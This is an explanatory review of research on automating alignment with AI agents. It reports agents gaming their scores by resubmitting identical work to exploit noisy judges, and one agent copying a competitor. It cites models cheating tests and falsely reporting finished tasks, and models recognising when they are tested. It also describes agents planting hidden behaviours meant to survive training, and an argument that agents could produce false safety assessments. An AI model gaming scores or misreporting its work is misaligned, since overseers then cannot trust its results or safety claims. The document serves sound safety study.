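Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues then carried the ideas out. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The human researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas. The comparison is therefore between unrevised human ideas and the best of roughly 150 agent attempts, and the team does not treat it as a direct contest. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the capability check.

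Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. In an experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach.

This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where assigned directions helped a great deal. The weak-to-strong comparison used one team of agents per condition, while the jailbreak experiment used seven, so the jailbreak result is more reliable. The problems also differ, since the agents in the August study began with a survey of published methods for a well-known failure. Variety may matter less when a good approach is already in the literature.

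The researchers repeated two of the searches with an LLM judge that rejected any proposal it rated too predictable, with mixed results. For sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the audits. For power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the winning method did much better in the audits.

### Explanations written before the results

The August study included an unusual safeguard against HARKing. Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and why it should work. The system locked the paper before anyone saw a result, and a monitor compared the paper with the code, so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing which method performed best.

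This prevents only one kind of post-hoc justification. The agents wrote a reasoned motivation for each of 1,601 methods, including those that failed, so whichever method won was bound to have a convincing explanation written before the result. The winning deception method, for example, trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. According to its paper, this would teach the model to respond to the truth of a statement and not to the pressure around it. The method's high score shows that the training helped, but not that it helped for this reason. Removing the pairs and training again would test the explanation better.

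The researchers also used AI monitors to look for cheating, and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since the monitors could have missed some cases.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure. Much alignment research has no clear criteria for success, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human judgement of such work is systematically flawed. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 post by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three runs, one of which had an extreme form of this problem.

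In each run, a team of four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. They could see one another's submissions on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. An LLM judge then rated how closely the agent's goal matched what the researchers wanted.

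One team of agents had to teach a model invented associations, such as which colour, animal and shape belong together. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. Questioning showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and that another had made more than ten nearly identical submissions because it thought random variation might raise its score.

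Another team of agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new team also noticed that it had reached the maximum score and built harder tests.

The third team had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing for a fixed position, that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers pick up Claude's opinions by talking to it. LLM judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post's content had barely changed, and most edits affected only wording or sentence order.

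The agents quickly worked out that the scores were noisy, since identical text could get 5.75 or 3.0. They started resubmitting the same text repeatedly in the hope of a high score, and seldom looked for new evidence. Resubmitting is a sensible way to maximise the score, because if the judges' errors follow a bell curve, the best of 20 identical submissions will on average score nearly two standard deviations above what the text deserves.

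The researchers tried three times to get the agents back to work. First they asked for new approaches, and the agents changed the phrasing slightly more than before. Then they changed how the score was calculated, but the agents studied the new system, decided it was noisy too and went back to resubmitting. Finally, they gave the agents a human researcher's draft of the post. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it.

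### Fixed conclusion or noisy score

The Arcadia researchers caution that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour. The agents may have inferred from such a one-sided task that misrepresenting results was acceptable. This is plausible, but the case studies had no control group. The three runs differed in tasks and scoring as well as in whether the conclusion was fixed, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

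Other evidence suggests that a noisy score is enough by itself to lead agents to chase lucky results. An agent in the run on invented associations also did this, though nobody had told it what to conclude. Resubmitting for luck was the most common form of cheating in the August study too. In the comments on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a reader describes asking Claude Fable to write a program that redraws pictures as polygons. The reader told the model that only a hidden final test counted, yet its last 13 submissions used the same method with different random numbers.

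The fixed conclusion could still have made matters worse. An honest investigator has a reason to keep looking, because the claim may turn out to be false or too broad. These agents could only make the same case sound better. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask half the teams to argue for the claim and half to find out whether it is true. Within each half, some teams would get scores from a noisy judge and others would get the average of many ratings. The researchers could then count how much new evidence each team found and how much of it went against the claim.

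The run in which the score reached its limit was the most successful of the three, and the Arcadia team suggests that the agents did good work because they could no longer raise their score. But their task also had a fairly objective test, which was whether the hidden behaviour survived further training. The August study shows that agents can produce useful methods while trying to raise a score, at least when the score combines several benchmarks, so the quality of the score may matter more than whether there is one.

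The team repeated the blog-post run with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, letting it run for 16 hours rather than six and not intervening. The agents again resubmitted identical text. The agents in both runs also independently chose the same main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a popular AI testing program, probably because similar models have similar habits.

The human researcher judged the run on invented associations too generously, and was also partly wrong to dismiss the repeat run as a failure. In the repeat run, one agent restarted with an empty memory and began to collect and analyse posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

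Asking the agents about their goals uncovered both mistakes, but it is not a reliable check. The Arcadia team acknowledges that an agent could lie. A reader adds that asking an agent how it would behave without competition strongly hints at the expected answer, and that the record of what it submitted is better evidence. That record has hundreds of entries, and their language becomes harder to understand as a run goes on. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

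## Whether automated alignment research could justify a false claim of safety

A company may rely on a safety assessment when it decides whether to release a model. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive.

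### The argument in five steps

They consider a plan that draws on AI alignment proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. Each generation of agents works with people to align the next one. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to align its own successor.

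The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They are concerned with researchers who fail and believe they have succeeded, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The programme needs an assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk. "Calibrated" means that if a developer gives many agents a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them turn out to be scheming.
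2. Producing the assessment takes judgements that people make badly. Nobody can safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers use indirect measures such as honesty tests. Someone then has to decide how much each result reveals and how to combine them all. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed.
3. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss.
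4. Many outputs will contain the same errors, because the agents share weights and training data, the studies share methods and assumptions, and the reviewers share biases.
5. The developer may deploy the agent before anyone finds the error. Nineteenth-century physicists could believe in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and theory corrected them. A misaligned AI could do catastrophic damage before any such correction.

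*TASTE* found that safety researchers barely agreed about which proposals were good, which gives the second step some support. But disagreement is different from systematic error, because averaging many opinions reduces disagreement without removing a bias that everyone shares.

To illustrate the third step, suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' ratings removes exactly those 90, the work is much better, but the reviewers can't see any of the ten errors that remain. They now find nothing wrong, so a clean review no longer helps to tell sound work from flawed work.

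Bowkis and colleagues suggest that research done by AI agents could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research, because agents produce more work than people can read carefully and some of their mistakes are strange. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. This is possible, but they have no data on how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

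Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that agents fake success. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. However, the developers caught these cases, which is how the rates are known. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as the tasks get harder.

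### A low-risk answer as the conclusion

The wish for a low-risk assessment can easily become a conclusion chosen in advance, though Bowkis and colleagues do not describe it that way. A developer who wants a safe model can legitimately work on making it safer. But if the same wish affects how people measure the risk, they are like the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's story, who writes his conclusion at the bottom of the page before he writes the arguments for it.

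The demand for calibration should prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than the demand for low risk. Anyone can read the risk estimate at the end of an assessment, but checking its calibration requires a long record of similar assessments and knowledge of which models really were scheming. So managers and reviewers can reward a low estimate immediately and may not notice for years that it was badly calibrated.

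Even honest researchers could end up justifying a false claim of safety. A team that gets a worrying test result will naturally look for a bug in the test, but it may not look as hard after a reassuring one. The AI analysts with assigned views on immigration behaved this way, and each of their objections was reasonable.

Repeated attempts make a false claim of safety more likely. Suppose an assessment wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, and a developer retrains and reassesses a model each time it fails. If the retraining never fixes the real fault and the assessment's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of eight versions passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The final report would describe only the version that passed. Retraining often fixes faults, so a pass after several failures can be genuine. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many versions failed and what changed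 between them.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, so suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming.

If the ten results are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

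3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Someone who started at even odds would put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000. But if the results agree only because they all rest on the same assumption, the other nine papers add nothing to the first. The ratio is then still 3 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 25%.

Real cases fall somewhere in between, and a small doubt about the shared assumption matters more than one might expect. Suppose that, when the assumption holds, each study reports "safe" 90% of the time for a safe agent and 30% of the time for a scheming one. When it fails, all ten report "safe" whatever the agent is like. Let ε be the probability that it fails. The ratio for ten favourable studies is

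[(1 − ε) × 0.9¹⁰ + ε] ÷ [(1 − ε) × 0.3¹⁰ + ε].

With ε at 1%, this comes to about 35, not 59,000. With ε at 10%, it is about 4. More studies of the same kind can't solve the problem, because the ratio can never exceed 1/ε. (At 1%, five favourable studies give a ratio of 48, so the next five slightly *weaken* the case. A perfect record is just what a broken test would produce.)

Different kinds of evidence help far more. If five of the studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 1% chance of failing, the ratio rises to 48 × 48, or about 2,300. Likewise, ten studies that find danger but share a flaw deserve less weight than ten independent ones.

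Safety testing may already rely on such an assumption, because many tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports early signs of this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team found that one training dataset was causing much of the test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. They removed the dataset, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He thinks test awareness explains little of the recent improvement in test results. He may well be right, but the calculation shows why a developer would want to be very sure.

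### The case for automation

Leike has defended automated alignment research since he worked at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that people only need an AI that is better than they are at alignment research and aligned well enough to do it. They don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, and can instead evaluate the AI's work, which he thinks is easier than producing it.

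His examples include sport, where spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning, and smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, even though four reviews take about 12 hours in total and a paper usually takes over 1,000 hours of work.

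That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees could also agree and both be wrong, since they may share blind spots. Still, their agreement shows that brief reviews contain some information, which is all Leike claims.

He also points out that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. This is a good reply to people who would trust the same research if humans had done it, but it gives no reason to think that either humans or AI can solve alignment.

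In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith explains why a human colleague's work may be easier to trust than an AI's. People evaluate both the work and the process behind it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could invent the details. Researchers usually know that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may not know this about an AI.

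Carlsmith expects evaluation to fail in several ways even if the AI isn't scheming. The AI may play to the reviewer's biases or cheat on the measure of success, or the reviewer may not know how to judge the output.

These problems are more serious in some kinds of research than in others. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about research that has a number to improve, such as how often a model lies in a test, and about what he calls normal science, where researchers argue about how to interpret results but can run another experiment. He worries most about conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about future technology, where people can do little more than think and argue, and where their track record is much weaker.

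His main reason for hope is that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation itself. One experiment could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and test whether a person who doesn't know the subject can pick the true one. Researchers could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Methods that work on such questions might help people judge conceptual research. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, since they can't automate biology or business strategy without good ways to evaluate the work.

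Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher as good as the best human experts without major untestable conceptual advances. But he acknowledges that the safety case for such a system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think a false claim of safety could arise at this step, because the estimate could be wrong even if all the experiments were sound.

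### Work that looks right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects human ignorance to be the main obstacle. He compares AI developers to a client who hires an expert but knows too little to ask for the right thing or to notice that the expert has failed. In the disaster he considers most typical, an early AI that isn't scheming offers a plausible but wrong method for aligning a far more powerful system. Because the AI's developer doesn't know the method is wrong, it builds the system and can't learn from the mistake in time.

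Wentworth calls this kind of work "slop". A commenter on *Anti slop interventions*, an online discussion of the problem, asks why the AI's ideas for making itself more powerful wouldn't be slop too. If they were, the dangerous system would never be built. The commenter thinks building a superintelligence of any sort is easier than building an aligned one, partly because developers can use trial and error. This seems to put Wentworth's worry better. An AI might be equally careless in both kinds of research, but a failed attempt to raise a model's capabilities shows up in its scores, while a failed attempt to align it may not.

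A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, raises the related objection that selecting the strategies that look best to a reviewer also selects those that fool the reviewer. The advantage of evaluation over generation may therefore disappear just when developers rely on it. Leike accepts that developers can over-optimise any measure of research quality until the work looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thinks a measure can be useful for a while before that happens. It is difficult for developers to know when to stop optimising.

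According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that developers will not have enough time to learn from repeated attempts before AI reaches human level. Leike replies that models improve in steps, so safeguards can improve with them.

The record of 2025 partly supports Leike. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception in tests, and Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in automated audits. But people could see these failures and could still read the models' work. Leike himself calls this alignment "on easy mode" and says that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand remains unsolved. His evidence shows that developers can correct failures they detect before serious harm occurs, but Yudkowsky and Bowkis's team are worried about failures that developers don't detect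 in time.

### Most errors or the important ones

Much of this disagreement depends on what evaluation has to achieve. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 50 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 48. That detection rate would be excellent in almost any science. The safety assessment is probably fine if the two missed errors concern minor details, but if one of those results wrongly concludes that the model can't recognise its tests, hundreds of other results may be worthless.

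Leike's examples show that people can often separate good work from bad with reasonable effort. This is enough to make automated research useful, since a developer can discard bad ideas and test the rest. To support a claim of safety, reviewers must also catch the errors that would change the decision to deploy, including any that agents and people are both inclined to make.

Carlsmith's proposed experiments come closer to measuring this. Researchers could plant serious errors in a body of work and count how many the reviewers find. But the result would apply only to the kinds of errors someone thought to plant, and reviewers might do worse on errors nobody had imagined.

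Wentworth's story and the argument by Bowkis and colleagues show how an important error could survive, but not how often one would. An assessment's main conclusion can hold despite some errors if it has several supports that would fail for different reasons. A reviewer with only a partial understanding can also catch some serious errors, as Wentworth accepts. He thinks the best remedy is for the people who commission the research to learn more about alignment themselves.

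### Measurable work, generalisation and smaller questions

Most people in this debate would start with work that has measurable outcomes. Anthropic's automated researchers have already reduced ten measurable alignment failures, and Leike lists other areas with usable measures, including automated attempts to break a model's safeguards. Progress in these areas makes models safer and gives people practice in catching agents that cheat, but developers still don't learn from it how much a good score reveals about a much more capable model.

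Leike suggests that where good measures are missing, models could try many things, with the findings filtered and the most interesting ones replicated many times. Replication does not remove an error that every repeat shares, and filtering for interesting findings will favour such errors if they make results look better. His team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025.

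Developers might also train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that they can't. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can check only the first two. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second for some indication of how it will do on the third. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a better one. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests. Leike warned in 2022 that a developer who mainly relies on generalisation is "flying blind", because nobody would notice when the generalisation stopped working.

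Another approach is to split a judgement into parts that people can evaluate more easily. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue until the dispute comes down to one point that a person can check. Irving helped propose this method in 2018, but he and his colleagues now see two problems with using it here. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them.

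Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes map such dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which claims affect which others and how strongly. That should help with shared assumptions that people know about. For the unknown ones, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the condensed version, and better predictions would earn a higher score. People would have less to read, but they would still have to find any mistakes themselves, because a faithful summary of mistaken research would also get a high score.

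### Arguing for danger and setting limits beforehand

If the wish to find low risk distorts the assessment, a developer could pay another team to argue that the model is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. That experiment would test the reviewers, while a team arguing against the release of a real model would test the safety claim directly.

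Such a team would also start from a fixed conclusion, and a capable AI can write a worrying report about any model. The developer should therefore judge the team by what it finds, such as a situation in which the model reliably misbehaves or an assumption that fails when tested. Finding nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that the team would have found a real problem. The developer can estimate how likely that is by planting flaws. If the team finds 80% of them, and real flaws are equally easy to find, then finding no real flaws favours safety by 1 to 0.2, or 5 to 1. If real flaws are much harder to find, the ratio is close to 1.

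The team should also use different models and methods than the researchers it is checking. Two groups of agents running on the same model may argue opposite sides and still overlook the same thing. True independence may be hard to achieve, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

A developer can also decide beforehand what would count against safety, as researchers do when they preregister a study. Before training a model, it could publish which results would stop the release, how many retrained versions it may assess, and how it will combine the evidence. It could also reserve some tests that nobody may use until the end. This would make it much harder to explain away a bad result or to keep retraining until a version passes. Under Leike's principle that the developer must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, an ambiguous result would mean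 no release.

No list written in advance can include a danger nobody has thought of. The rules should therefore let unexpected evidence stop a release, but not let a new argument excuse a failed test. Some tests will be faulty, so this would delay some safe models while people repaired the test and ran it again. Someone other than the team that wants to release the model would also have to enforce the rules, or the developer could rewrite the limits after seeing the results.
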